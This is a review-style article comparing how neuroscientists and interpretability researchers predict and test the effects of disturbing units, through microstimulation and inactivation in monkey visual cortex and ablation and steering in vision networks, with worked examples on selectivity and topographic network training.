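# Predicting and then testing what happens when units are disturbed, in vision networks and in visual cortex

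## Testing a unit by intervening on it

Neuroscientists who study vision and researchers who study artificial neural networks can both record the activity of many units while a system processes a picture. Recording alone does not show which of those units the system relies on to identify the picture's content, so both fields also silence some units and excite others, and look for changes in the system's answers. A few groups now also predict how much each disturbance will change behaviour before they test it.

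In networks, this work is part of interpretability, the field that tries to explain what goes on inside trained networks. Interpretability researchers disturb units, which are single elements of a network's internal activity. Neuroscientists work with sites instead, because an electrode in the brain excites whatever neurons lie near its tip. A site is a small patch of cortex that one electrode reaches, or the matching patch in a model's simulated cortex. An intervention is any change that a researcher makes directly to internal activity while the input stays the same.

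### Responding to faces and recognising them

Suppose a phone's photo album sorts pictures by the people in them, and one unit in its network becomes strongly active whenever a face is in view. The network might use that activity to tell two sisters apart. Or the unit might respond to skin tones, and its activity might feed only the step that corrects the brightness of faces. Recordings of the unit over a million holiday pictures would look much the same in both cases, with high activity for faces and low activity for beaches. Setting the unit to zero would make the album mix up the sisters in the first case, while in the second it would still name them correctly but show their faces a bit dark.

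Real units can also carry information that the network does not use. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* describes units that respond selectively to faces in untrained networks. A separate classifier that read just one of these units could distinguish faces from other objects better than chance, but the network had no task in which to use that information. Brains may contain similar cases. Cicmil and Krug (2015), in *Playing the electric light orchestra*, warn that some neurons might merely "echo" information that later stages ignore. In their example, neurons in visual cortex respond consistently to differences between the two eyes' images even when one image has its contrast reversed, although a viewer of such a pair sees no coherent depth. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) accordingly treat the presence of information as one claim and its use by downstream neurons as a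 further one, which researchers can test by manipulating the activity and watching behaviour.

Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, argue that evidence is causal when the experimenter sets a variable at random, independently of everything else. Whatever then changes with that variable depends on it causally. If nobody set the variable, the dependence is a correlation, however strong. They therefore reject the simple division in which recording gives correlational evidence and stimulation gives causal evidence. In their hypothetical example, a marmoset judges where a sound comes from while an experimenter records its auditory neurons. Because the experimenter randomises the sound's position, the experiment shows that position causally affects both the neurons and the animal's choices, but the link between the neurons and the choices remains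 correlational. Similarly, a researcher who shows faces and houses in random order learns that faces causally drive the unit, but gets only correlational evidence about whether the unit drives recognition.

Intervening on the unit supplies the missing randomisation, but the result is easy to overinterpret. In another of Jazayeri and Afraz's imagined experiments, a researcher uses light to control the neurons that run from area A to area B in a mouse, and the mouse's behaviour changes. Those neurons evidently influence behaviour, but area B may not be involved, because the disturbance could have affected behaviour by another route. They also repeat an old riddle: if removing a transistor from a radio makes the sound noisier, was the transistor's function to reduce noise? An intervention can establish that a behaviour depends on a unit, but it is harder to determine what the unit contributes.

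### From picture to answer

Signals from the retina travel along the optic nerve to a relay, the lateral geniculate nucleus, and then to primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the brain. Researchers distinguish more than 30 visual areas in primates, including V1. The ventral stream, the most important route for recognising objects, runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to inferior temporal (IT) cortex, its highest level. Neurons in V1 and V2 respond to simple local features, such as a bar at a certain angle and place, and neighbouring patches of V1 handle neighbouring parts of the scene. This map of the visual field weakens along the ventral stream, and in IT a neuron's position is more closely related to the kind of object it responds to. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* describes IT as a set of parallel networks, each specialised for some aspect of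 shape or colour, including a system of patches for faces.

A convolutional network, the kind of vision network that most resembles this arrangement, also works in stages. *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* (2024) lists the usual ones as convolutional, pooling and fully connected layers. A convolutional layer slides many small filters across the image and measures how well each filter matches at each position. The resulting map for one filter is a channel. Pooling layers shrink these maps by summarising small neighbourhoods, and fully connected layers combine the results into scores for the possible answers. Early filters pick up edges and colours, while later ones, which take earlier maps as input, can respond to whole parts of objects. A unit in such a network may be a single neuron (one position in one map), a whole channel, or a learned feature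 direction, which is a weighted mixture of many neurons that a researcher extracts and treats as a single unit.

The tuning of a unit or site is the set of inputs it responds to most. Selectivity is tuning expressed as a number. For example, one criterion for a face-selective unit in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* is a 2:1 ratio of responses. Tuning is harder to describe in words. According to *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, most neurons in visual cortex respond strongly to pictures with little in common, so a single neuron might respond to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. "Face unit" is shorthand for a unit that scored high on faces among the pictures tested.

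### Ablation, steering and microstimulation

Ablation removes a unit's contribution. The researcher sets its activity to zero, or to another value that carries no information about the current picture, such as the unit's average over many pictures. The choice matters because zero is not always neutral. If a unit's activity is usually 5 and rises to 7 for a face, zero may be a value that the later layers never normally receive from it.

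Steering raises or lowers a unit's activity without removing it. Suppose a layer's activity is a list of numbers *h*, and the unit is a direction *v* in that layer. The researcher replaces *h* with *h* + α*v*. A positive α pushes the layer's activity towards the feature, and a negative α pushes it away.

Microstimulation sends small electric pulses through an electrode inside the brain to make nearby neurons fire. It resembles steering, but with much less control. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) used a network to decide where to stimulate two monkeys. On each stimulated trial, they delivered about 60 pulses of 50 microamps, at 300 pulses per second for 200 milliseconds. They could choose the electrode and the current, but not which neurons fired or how much each one fired.

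Researchers need another tool, such as a drug, to silence cortex. Recordings had shown that activity in inferior temporal (IT) cortex predicts how monkeys behave when they recognise objects, but lesions of IT had given contradictory results, often with no lasting visual deficit, so the activity might have been a by-product. In *Selective behavioral deficits from focal inactivation of primate inferior temporal (IT) cortex*, Rajalingham, Lee and DiCarlo (2018) tested this by injecting muscimol, which temporarily silences neurons, into millimetre-sized regions of IT, 25 times across two monkeys. Performance fell by an average of 0.2 in d′, a measure of how well an observer tells two things apart, on which 0 means guessing. It did not fall in this way in otherwise identical sessions without the drug. The impaired comparisons also differed between sites, and one injection might make it harder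 for the monkey to tell some pairs of objects apart without affecting others. These results are causal evidence that IT contributes to object recognition at the scale of a millimetre.

### Measuring a change in choices

An intervention that biases perception has to be measured differently from one that damages it. Mehrer and colleagues used sequences of seven generated images that change gradually from one extreme to the other. On each trial, the monkey saw one of the seven, then images 1 and 7 side by side, and looked at whichever seemed more like the image it had just seen. Plotting how often the monkey chose image 7 against the shown image's position in the sequence gives a curve called a psychometric function.

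In this invented example, image 1 is a teapot and image 7 is a face. Each entry is the proportion of trials on which the animal chose the face.

| Image shown | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stimulation | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Stimulation | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

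If the points are joined by straight lines and neighboring images are one unit apart, the area under each curve is the sum of its seven values minus half the first and half the last. The area is 3.50 − 0.50 = 3.00 without stimulation and 4.10 − 0.50 = 3.60 with it, so the change in area, ΔAUC, is +0.60. Dividing this by the six units of width gives an average shift of 0.10, which means the stimulated animal chose the face about ten percentage points more often across the range. It also chose the face half the time at a less face-like image. This 50/50 point, which *A neural correlate of perceptual segmentation in macaque middle temporal cortical area* calls the point of subjective equality, moved from image 4 to about image 3.2.

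The size of ΔAUC depends on the width of the horizontal axis. Mehrer and colleagues plot values up to about 1.4 for their model, which would be impossible on an axis of width 1, so a ΔAUC of 0.6 does not mean a shift of 60 percentage points. ΔAUC also measures bias and can miss impairment. If stimulation blinded the animal to the pictures and it guessed on every trial, all seven values would be 0.50, the area would be 3.00, and ΔAUC would be zero. Accuracy or d′ is the better measure for an ablation that might impair performance without biasing choices.

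### The procedure

If researchers can measure a behaviour numerically and disturb units, they can run the same test in a monkey and in a network.

1. Choose a behaviour and decide how to score it. This might be ΔAUC on a sequence from teapot to face, or a network's accuracy at telling two breeds of dog apart.
2. Predict the effect for each unit. Whatever supplies the forecast is the predictor, and a per-unit prediction says how much intervening on this particular unit or site will change the score. "IT matters for recognising objects" is too loose to count.
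3. Fix the predictions. The researcher writes them down, along with every setting that went into them, before seeing any result. A simulated electrode has a setting for how far the current spreads, for example, and someone who already knew the outcome could pick the spread that fits.
4. Intervene on one unit or site at a time. In an animal the stimulated trials should be mixed at random with unstimulated ones, so that tiredness or a change of mood falls equally on both. Mehrer and colleagues split theirs half and half.
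5. Compare the predicted changes with the measured ones, unit by unit. A forecast that a unit will do nothing is as much a part of the test as a forecast of a large effect.

### Two meanings of "model"

Both fields follow these steps, but they use the artificial network differently. In the cortical experiments, the network is the model used at step 2, and the real system is the animal's brain, where step 4 takes place. In interpretability, the network is the real system because researchers want to explain its behaviour. The model is whatever produced the prediction, which could be as simple as the unit's tuning or as complex as a simplified copy of the whole network. The terms can be confusing because machine-learning researchers call any trained network a model. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes the two fields as having swapped aims, with neuroscience increasingly concerned with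 prediction and machine learning with causal explanation. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) treats the network as both a rough model of the brain and a system to study. It argues that the resemblance is close enough to make the network a fair testing ground, so neuroscientists should find out whether their tools work on it.

A failed prediction has more possible causes when it concerns a monkey's brain than when it concerns a unit in a network. In the monkey's case, the network may differ from the brain, the simulated pulse may differ from the real one, or the researcher may have matched the electrode to the wrong patch of the model. If the prediction was about the network's own unit and the code worked as intended, the predictor is at fault.

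The quality of the interventions differs just as much between networks and cortex. According to the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a researcher studying a network can record every neuron on any number of images without noise, ablate any neuron or set it to a chosen value, and inspect the connections. Colleagues elsewhere can load the identical network and study the same neuron, such as number 447 in layer 4c of the image classifier InceptionV1, which detects cars. Even in a network, though, researchers cannot test everything. The deepest layer of the networks that Mehrer and colleagues used has 25,088 units. Ablating each one in turn is routine, but there are about 315 million pairs. *Trading places* points out that the number of interventions needed to explain a circuit completely can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

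An electrode array allows intervention at only a few dozen sites, and the results are noisy. The arrays in the monkey experiment had 64 electrodes each. To avoid damaging tissue, the researchers kept the electrodes they stimulated at least 1.6 millimetres apart, later 1.2, and in the first monkey they tested 13 sites in one experiment and 9 in the next. A monkey can also choose differently on different trials with the same picture and pulse, whereas their network always made the same choice. With 50 trials per image, a true proportion of 0.50 typically varies by about 0.07 in either direction by chance, which is a sizeable fraction of the largest shift in the table above. More trials would reduce this noise, but the signal from the implants was deteriorating. The implants have since been removed from both animals, so those sites cannot be stimulated again.

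## How well a unit's tuning predicts the effect of disturbing it

The simplest way to predict the effect of disturbing a unit is to use its tuning. A researcher who has recorded which pictures excite a site can predict that stimulating it will push choices towards those pictures, and that the push will be larger where the tuning is stronger. Similarly, ablating a unit should hurt performance on whatever it prefers. These predictions don't require a model of the rest of the system, so a simulation is worth building only if it predicts better. In visual cortex, predictions from tuning have often been right, especially about the direction of an effect. They have done worse in artificial networks, where researchers have argued since 2018 about whether selective units matter at all.

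### Choices that follow a site's tuning

The best-known experiments took place in the middle temporal area (MT), which processes motion and lies outside the ventral stream. An MT neuron fires most for one direction of motion, and neurons with similar preferences sit close together. Around 1990, Salzman and colleagues trained monkeys to watch a patch of moving dots and report its overall direction with an eye movement. They stimulated a site in MT at 10 microamps on a random half of the trials, and varied the share of dots that moved in the site's preferred direction. The monkeys reported that direction more often on stimulated trials, whether the dots were easy or hard to judge.

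Cicmil and Krug, who review these experiments, report that with a current of 80 microamps the directional bias disappeared and the monkeys became worse at the task overall. Moving the electrode by about 100 micrometres also removed the bias. Tuning apparently predicted the effect only while the current stayed among neurons that shared a preference.

The monkeys had nothing to gain from following the stimulation, since they earned a drink only for judging the dots correctly and missed one whenever the current tipped them towards the wrong answer. They also do not seem to have noticed the pulses. On unstimulated trials they leaned towards the direction opposite to the one the current favoured, apparently to even out their two answers over a session. A monkey that could tell the trials apart would have done better to lean that way only on stimulated trials.

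Experiments with faces suggested that the strength of a site's tuning matters as well as its direction. In 2006, Afraz, Kiani and Esteky trained monkeys to sort pictures into faces and non-faces, and stimulated sites in IT at 50 microamps for 50 milliseconds. According to Cicmil and Krug, stimulating face-selective sites strongly biased the monkeys towards answering "face", and the size of the bias depended on how selective the site was.

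Stimulating face patches, the clusters of face-selective neurons in IT, produced a similar gradient in a different task. Two monkeys judged whether two successive pictures showed the same individual, and stimulation made them more likely to answer "different". Across 14 sessions, the effect on pairs of different faces correlated at 0.70 with the face selectivity measured by a brain scan at the electrode's position. The effect on apples, citrus fruit, teapots and clocks did not correlate significantly with face selectivity.

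Verhoef, Vogels and Janssen (2015), in *Effects of Microstimulation in the Anterior Intraparietal Area during Three-Dimensional Shape Categorization*, quantified the relationship between a site's tuning and the effect of stimulating it. Their monkeys judged whether a surface made of dots was convex or concave. Only the difference between the two eyes' images revealed the shape, and the researchers made the task harder by giving some dots random depths. They expressed each effect of stimulation as a sideways shift of the psychometric function, measured as the percentage of dots they would have had to add to the shape to change the monkey's choices as much as the current did. If a curve runs from 0 to 1 within the tested range, this shift equals ΔAUC.

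Across eight sites in IT, the correlation between tuning and shift was 0.88, and the average shift was 12%. The correlation is high, but with so few sites its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.46 to 0.98 by the usual approximation.

The sample was larger in the anterior intraparietal area (AIP), a region of parietal cortex that also contains neurons tuned to 3D shape. In one monkey, stimulation moved choices towards the site's preferred shape by an average of 10.2% over 16 tuned sites, and the shift was significant at nine of them. When the researchers included 23 sites without tuning, the correlation between tuning and shift was 0.63, so tuning accounted for about 40% of the variation in shift. Both measures are positive for convex and negative for concave, so part of the correlation arises because choices moved towards the preferred shape, regardless of how far they moved.

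The other half of the forecast was that disturbing untuned sites would have no effect, and on average it had none. But six of the 23 sites produced a significant bias, three towards convex and three towards concave, when chance would produce about one. A flat tuning curve is therefore a less reliable sign that disturbing a site will have no effect than the average suggests.

In this monkey, choice probability predicted the size of the shift better than tuning did, and it also needs only recordings. It measures how closely a site's activity follows the animal's choices from trial to trial. Over 12 sites, it correlated at 0.82 with the size of the shift, and at 0.79 after the researchers controlled for the strength of tuning. Choice probability may have predicted the result better because it carries some information about whether the site's activity goes along with the decision, whereas a tuning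 curve describes what drives the site.

### Tuned sites that did something else

In the second monkey, contrary to the same prediction, stimulating 28 tuned sites in AIP moved choices away from the preferred shape, by 5.6% on average. Of those sites, 25 preferred convex shapes, but stimulation produced more "concave" answers whether a site preferred convex shapes, preferred concave shapes or was untuned.

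Verhoef and colleagues traced this to eye movements. The monkeys answered by looking at one of two targets, and AIP also contains activity related to planning such movements. In a second task, without shapes, both monkeys had to look at whichever target appeared first. Stimulation biased the second monkey towards the "concave" target as much as showing that target 43 milliseconds earlier would have, compared with 8.7 milliseconds in the first monkey. The shape tuning was real in both animals, but in the second the current probably also drove a stronger signal that was not visible in the shape recordings.

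A prediction based on tuning can also fail because the effect of stimulation can depend on the task. Uka and DeAngelis stimulated MT sites tuned to depth while monkeys did two tasks. In the coarse task, the monkeys judged whether a noisy patch of dots was nearer or farther than the point they were looking at. In the fine task, they detected a small difference in depth between a patch and the ring around it. Stimulation biased the coarse judgements but did not affect the fine ones, even though some MT neurons were sensitive enough to account for the monkeys' performance in the fine task.

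Uka and DeAngelis's explanation is that most MT neurons signal depth relative to the point of gaze, whereas the fine task depends on depth relative to neighbouring surfaces. Many neurons in area V4 signal relative depth, and stimulating V4 does bias fine judgements. A prediction based only on MT tuning curves would have been the same for both tasks, and therefore wrong for one of them.

Neurons in the dorsal part of the medial superior temporal area (MSTd) respond to the direction in which an animal is heading, using both the flow of the visual scene and signals from the balance organs of the inner ear. Stimulating MSTd biased monkeys' judgements of heading when they relied on vision, but not when they relied on balance. Cicmil and Krug note that the stimulated sites were generally only weakly tuned to the balance signals. Weak tuning predicts a weak effect, so the missing effect is hardly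 a failure of prediction, and it counts for less than the similar result above.

Tuning to a feature that is irrelevant to the task can also influence the effect of stimulation. In *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*, DeAngelis and Newsome stimulated 102 MT sites in three monkeys that were judging only the direction of motion. In two of the monkeys, stimulating sites with no depth tuning biased judgments the most. Stimulating sites tuned to both direction and depth had little or no effect, even when the dots appeared at the sites' preferred depth. Predictions based only on direction tuning would have been similar for both kinds of site.

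The sites where stimulation changes judgements are sometimes slightly away from the tuned sites. Baba, Nishio and Komatsu (2021), in *Relationship Between the Activities of Gloss-Selective Neurons in the Macaque Inferior Temporal*, mapped neurons in IT that respond to how glossy an object looks, then stimulated the same region while two monkeys judged glossiness. Only 16 of their 270 recordings were gloss-selective, and nearly all of those preferred glossier objects. Stimulation significantly shifted judgements in 11 of 53 sessions, towards "glossier" in eight and "less glossy" in three. It had no effect at some sites with gloss-selective activity, and at one site that preferred high gloss it made objects look less glossy. Several of the sites where stimulation had the expected effect were a little in front of the selective ones.

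Eleven significant sessions are well above the two or three expected by chance, so the region very likely contributes to judging gloss. Individual sessions with no significant effect are less informative, because each session had only 15 stimulated trials per level of gloss. With so few trials, a measured proportion typically differs from a true value of 0.50 by about 0.13. Still, noise cannot easily explain a significant shift in the wrong direction. As one possible explanation, Baba and colleagues suggest that current excites passing nerve fibres more readily than cell bodies, so the neurons it affects may lie some way from the ones the electrode recorded. This displacement would not show in areas such as MT or a face patch, where similar neurons fill a wide region.

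Kumar, Mergan and Vogels (2022), in *It is not just the category*, also attribute the behavioural effects of stimulation in IT to a complex interaction of factors. Published studies probably overstate how well tuning predicts these effects, because, as Cicmil and Krug point out, experiments that found no effect are less common in the literature.

### Measuring selectivity in a network

Researchers can test tuning forecasts in networks on every unit, without noise and without having to publish only the sites that worked. Most of these tests use a selectivity index borrowed from neuroscience. The researcher averages a unit's activity over all the test images of each class, then compares the class with the highest average (μmax) with the mean over all the other classes (μ−max):

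selectivity = (μmax − μ−max) / (μmax + μ−max)

For units whose activity is never negative, the index ranges from 0, when the unit responds equally to every class, to 1, when it responds to only one class. These three invented units belong to a network with ten classes. Unit C's average activity is 4 for five of the classes and 0 for the other five.

| Unit | μmax | μ−max | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
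| A | 6 | 2 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| C | 4 | 1.78 | 0.38 |

Units A and B get the same score although A is a hundred times more active, so the index doesn't measure how much signal a unit passes on. Unit C scores lowest, but it might separate all the animals from all the vehicles, and removing it could do more harm than removing A or B.

### The dispute over class-selective units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) started the argument with *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, which tested whether a unit's selectivity predicted how much removing it increased a network's errors on new images. They removed units one at a time from three networks, which classified handwritten digits, small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and larger photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet). They removed each unit by setting its activity to zero, because replacing the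 activity with its average did more damage in their tests.

Greater selectivity did not mean greater damage when a unit was ablated. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was close to zero (0.095) in the digit network. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Depth explains some of this, because selectivity rises from early layers to late ones, while ablations did most damage in early layers. Pooling the layers therefore makes selective units look unimportant. When Morcos and colleagues analyzed the layers separately, the negative relationship came mostly from the early ones, and in later layers selectivity was unrelated to damage. They warned that explaining networks through their most selective units might be misleading.

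Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that Morcos and colleagues had missed the effect because they averaged accuracy over all classes. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. Ablating a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

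These figures are compatible because every class had the same number of test images, 200, so overall accuracy is the plain average of the 365 class accuracies. A fall of 0.2 points in that average means the network got a net 146 more of the 73,000 images wrong. Accuracy on youth hostels and bedrooms fell by a combined 38 points, which is 76 images. The other 363 classes account for the remaining 70, or about one image for every five classes. These are net figures because a few classes improved slightly. Both overall accuracies are rounded, so the true net loss could be anywhere from about 73 to 219 images.

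The bed unit was not unusual. More than half of the units in the same layer lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed, and the largest loss was 50 points. Some loss is expected when picking the worst of 365 classes, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with random mixtures of units, and the worst losses were smaller. Removing highly selective units did less harm to overall accuracy than removing less selective ones, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but more harm to the worst-affected class.

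Zhou and colleagues then made a forecast, which is rare in this literature. They trained five copies of the network from different random starting points, fitted a simple classifier on the units of three copies, and used it to predict which class would be damaged most by disturbing each unit in the other two. Given each unit's selectivity, the classifier was right 38% of the time. Guessing at random among the 365 classes would be right about 0.3% of the time, although always naming a commonly damaged class would do somewhat better. Tuning therefore contains a good deal of information about a unit's role, but the forecast was still wrong for most units.

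Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removed units from a digit-recognition network small enough to inspect unit by unit, with 20 units in its first hidden layer. Removing one of these lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points and ruined recognition of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. Removing another lowered it by 11.6 points, almost all from the digit 1. Four units made hardly any difference when removed. The unit that was easiest to describe, the one for the digit 1, was therefore far from the most important. Removing units in pairs did more damage than the sum of the two separate removals. This would happen if units can compensate for one another, in which case a small effect from removing one unit does not show that its information was unimportant.

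Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, avoided that problem by changing selectivity during training. A network learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures its errors. They subtracted from the loss a term α × μSI, where μSI is the average selectivity index over the network's units, so that training favours selective units when α is positive and suppresses them when it is negative. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, they cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no effect on accuracy. When they cut it almost to zero, accuracy fell by about two points. In another network, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering selectivity improved accuracy by more than two points. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy in every network they tried.

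This is good evidence that a network can classify images without class-selective units. Whether selectivity predicts the effect of disturbing units in a network that does have them is a separate question, and on that the class-by-class results of Zhou and colleagues still stand. Leavitt and Morcos also cite work by Ukita, who found that ablating units strongly tuned to the orientation of edges impaired accuracy more than ablating weakly tuned ones. Early layers detect edges, so class selectivity may have failed to predict the effects of ablation there partly because it measured the wrong kind of tuning.

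The contrast with cortex is also partly due to the choice of intervention. Suppose ten units each add 1 to a network's "face" score when a face is in view, and the network labels the image "face" whenever the score is above 5. Ablating one unit lowers the score to 9, which doesn't change the label. Steering one unit so that it adds 6 while a teapot is in view makes the network label the image "face". A forecast based on the unit's tuning would correctly predict the effect of steering but not of ablation. Most of the successes in monkeys came from stimulation, which resembles steering and acts on many similar neurons at once, whereas the dispute over networks was about removing single units.

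### Tests in current vision networks

In 2026, researchers moved from testing whether a unit's selectivity predicts the effect of disturbing it to comparing selectivity with other predictors. The clearest comparison is in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (Singh and Krishna, 2026), which studies a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and passes information between them. This transformer fills in the hidden parts of radar images. Speckle, a grainy noise in these images, makes its reconstructions worse.

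In an experiment by Singh and Krishna, neurons' tuning to speckle was a poor guide to the effect of repairing them. The researchers found 36 neurons that reliably responded more strongly to speckle than to similar patterns. To repair a set of neurons, they ran the network on a noisy image but gave those neurons the activity they would have had on the clean version. They then measured how much of the reconstruction's lost quality this recovered. Repairing the speckle-selective neurons recovered −2.5%, meaning the reconstruction got slightly worse. Repairing 64 other neurons in the network's first block, chosen by attribution (a forecast from the gradient of the network's score), recovered 44.1%. When the researchers held the speckle-selective neurons at their noisy values, 96.5% of that gain remained.

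Those two sets differ in size and position, so Singh and Krishna's test in deeper layers, which used equal numbers of neurons, is fairer. Choosing neurons by attribution recovered 18.8%, and choosing them by selectivity recovered −3.1%.

Sensitivity, another measure based on recordings, did better. Singh and Krishna ranked the neurons of the first block by how much their activity changed between the clean image and the noisy one. The top 64 recovered 29.1%, against 44.7% for attribution on the same images and at most 5.1% for random sets. Sensitivity thus recovered about two thirds as much as the gradient did, although only after interventions on whole layers had shown which block to look in. The selective neurons mostly responded to the lopsided distribution of brightness values that speckle produces. They detected noise well but contributed little to the network's reconstruction of the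 scene.

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, reached a similar conclusion for object classes. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network for ImageNet, they compared groups of channels that tend to be active together with groups that tend to contribute together, where a channel's contribution combines its activity with its effect on the output. For each class, they ablated the leading channels of the group most closely associated with it. Choosing channels by contribution worked better than choosing them by activity, and fewer channels had to be removed to abolish recognition of a class. For example, removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on the black widow spider and left accuracy on other classes largely intact. Contribution also worked better than activity in a vision transformer, although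 ablation was less effective there overall.

The analysis also shows that a tuning curve can't reveal whether a channel raises or lowers the score for a class. A channel that is highly active for a class may be lowering that class's score. Ablating it would then help the class, so the forecast would have the wrong sign.

Selectivity predicts the effect of a disturbance better when researchers disturb many selective units together and measure performance on the category those units prefer. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a topographic network, in which units have fixed places on a simulated sheet and learn to respond like their neighbours. Suppressing the top 10% of its face-selective units impaired face recognition in particular. When the researchers instead stimulated 15% of the face-selective units, the network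 reported a face for nearly every picture.

Networks that process sound behave in much the same way. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), silencing neurons specific to angry and happy speech reduced accuracy on those two emotions, while silencing random neurons had smaller and more scattered effects. There is less evidence for attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between patches. *I Walk the Line* (2026) compares ablating the heads that scored highest for following continuous contours with ablating random heads, and calls the results positive but somewhat preliminary. It measured how well a separate classifier could read objects from the network's activity, which is less direct than measuring the network's own behaviour.

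All three studies compare groups of units. The sound and attention-head studies compare the selected units with random ones, and the topographic study compares face-selective regions with regions selective for bodies, scenes and objects. None of them shows that the most selective unit is the most important one, and predicting the effect of disturbing a single unit requires that kind of ranking.

### When tuning is a good predictor

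Tuning best predicts the effect of stimulation in cortex where neighbouring neurons share it, and experimenters choose their sites accordingly. In *Causal contribution of optic flow signal in Macaque extrastriate visual cortex*, the researchers recorded at three positions about 100 micrometres apart and stimulated only where at least two consecutive positions had similar tuning. Verhoef and colleagues required the same shape preference for at least 125 micrometres on either side of the electrode. Even among the sites that met this criterion, larger clusters of similarly tuned neurons gave larger effects in the monkey whose stimulation effects matched the tuning, with a correlation of 0.59. Because these successes come from favourable sites, tuning is likely to predict effects less well for researchers using a fixed electrode array, who can't select the site under each electrode.

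The recordings also have to measure what the decision depends on, and even then the size of an effect seldom carries over from one task to another. Krug and colleagues stimulated MT while monkeys judged which way a transparent cylinder of dots was rotating, which requires direction and depth together. Stimulation favoured one rotation at a site tuned to rightward motion on the near surface and the opposite rotation at a site tuned to rightward motion on the far surface. The combined tuning predicts this reversal, but direction tuning alone could not. Yet the shifts were systematically larger than in an earlier experiment on flat patches, which had used the same current at sites with similarly strong depth tuning, so predicting their size would have required results from the same task.

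In networks, the effect of disturbing a unit depends on how training distributed information across units. Zhou and colleagues retrained the layer containing the bed unit with dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. This greatly reduced the largest drop in a class's accuracy that disturbing a single unit could cause. Batch normalisation, which rescales activity during training, also reduced it. Tuning predicts reasonably well which classes a late-layer unit affects if the network has few substitutes for that unit. It poorly predicts the effect on overall accuracy, or the effect of disturbing any unit that has substitutes.

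At well-clustered sites, in a task built around the recorded feature, tuning already predicts the direction of the measured shifts and correlates with them at 0.6 or more. A simulation of cortex that only matches tuning there adds nothing. To improve on tuning, it would have to predict the shifts more accurately at the sites where the two forecasts disagree.

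## Building a model of visual cortex that can be stimulated

A pulse excites nearby neurons, so a network can simulate one only if its units have physical positions, which the units of ordinary vision networks lack. In ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, the last convolutional layer has 512 channels, each of which measures its feature at the same 49 places in the image. The channels themselves have no natural order. Swapping channels 12 and 300, along with their connections, would not change the network's output. The network therefore doesn't specify which channels lie within half a millimetre of channel 12 and would be excited by a pulse there.

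In IT, neurons with similar tuning tend to cluster, so a small pulse excites many of them together. Training a topographic network produces a similar arrangement of units on its simulated sheet. If the units were scattered at random instead, one that prefers faces might sit between one that prefers wheels and one that prefers grass, and a pulse would excite all three.

### Training a network on a sheet

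Rajalingham and colleagues built an early topographic network to accompany their muscimol experiments. They placed the units in a late layer of AlexNet at random on a sheet, then trained the network to classify photographs while penalising differences between the correlation of two units' responses and the correlation expected for units that far apart. They based the expected correlations on recordings from IT neurons in other monkeys. Lee, Margalit and colleagues (2020), in *Topographic deep artificial neural networks reproduce the hallmarks*, used a penalty as a proxy for the length of the brain's wiring. Their networks developed clusters of face units that quantitatively matched the face patches of IT, as long as the training images were reasonably natural.

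In 2024, Margalit, Lee and colleagues extended the idea to every convolutional layer of ResNet-18 in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization*. The later stimulation experiments build on this version. Before training, they assign each unit a position on its layer's sheet, with units that respond to nearby parts of the image close together. They then adjust these positions to make smooth maps possible, and keep them fixed during training. A convolutional network applies the same filter across the whole image, so changing one filter changes units all over the sheet.

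The size of each sheet follows the surface area of the matching region in the human brain. Macaques have much smaller brains, so a simulated pulse that spreads 1 mm will probably cover a smaller share of a patch than a real one does in a macaque, unless the modeller rescales the sheet.

Training then reduces two losses at once. The task loss comes from SimCLR, a method that needs no labels. It makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and rewards the network for responding similarly to both copies and differently to other photographs. The spatial loss, SL, arranges the units. For each layer, the training program picks small neighbourhoods on the sheet and samples pairs of units from them. It calculates the correlation *r* between the two units' responses over a batch of images, and a measure of closeness *D* that shrinks with the distance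 *d* between them:

D = 1 / (d + 1)

SL = 1 − Corr(r, D)

Corr(r, D) is the correlation between similarity and closeness across all sampled pairs. SL is 0 when similarity rises with closeness in a perfect straight line, 1 when the two are unrelated, and 2 when the closest units are the least alike. Each layout in this invented example has only three pairs of units.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | SL |
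|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance *d* (mm) | 0.25 | 1 | 3 | |
| Closeness *D* | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.25 | |
| *r* in layout A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| *r* in layout B | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
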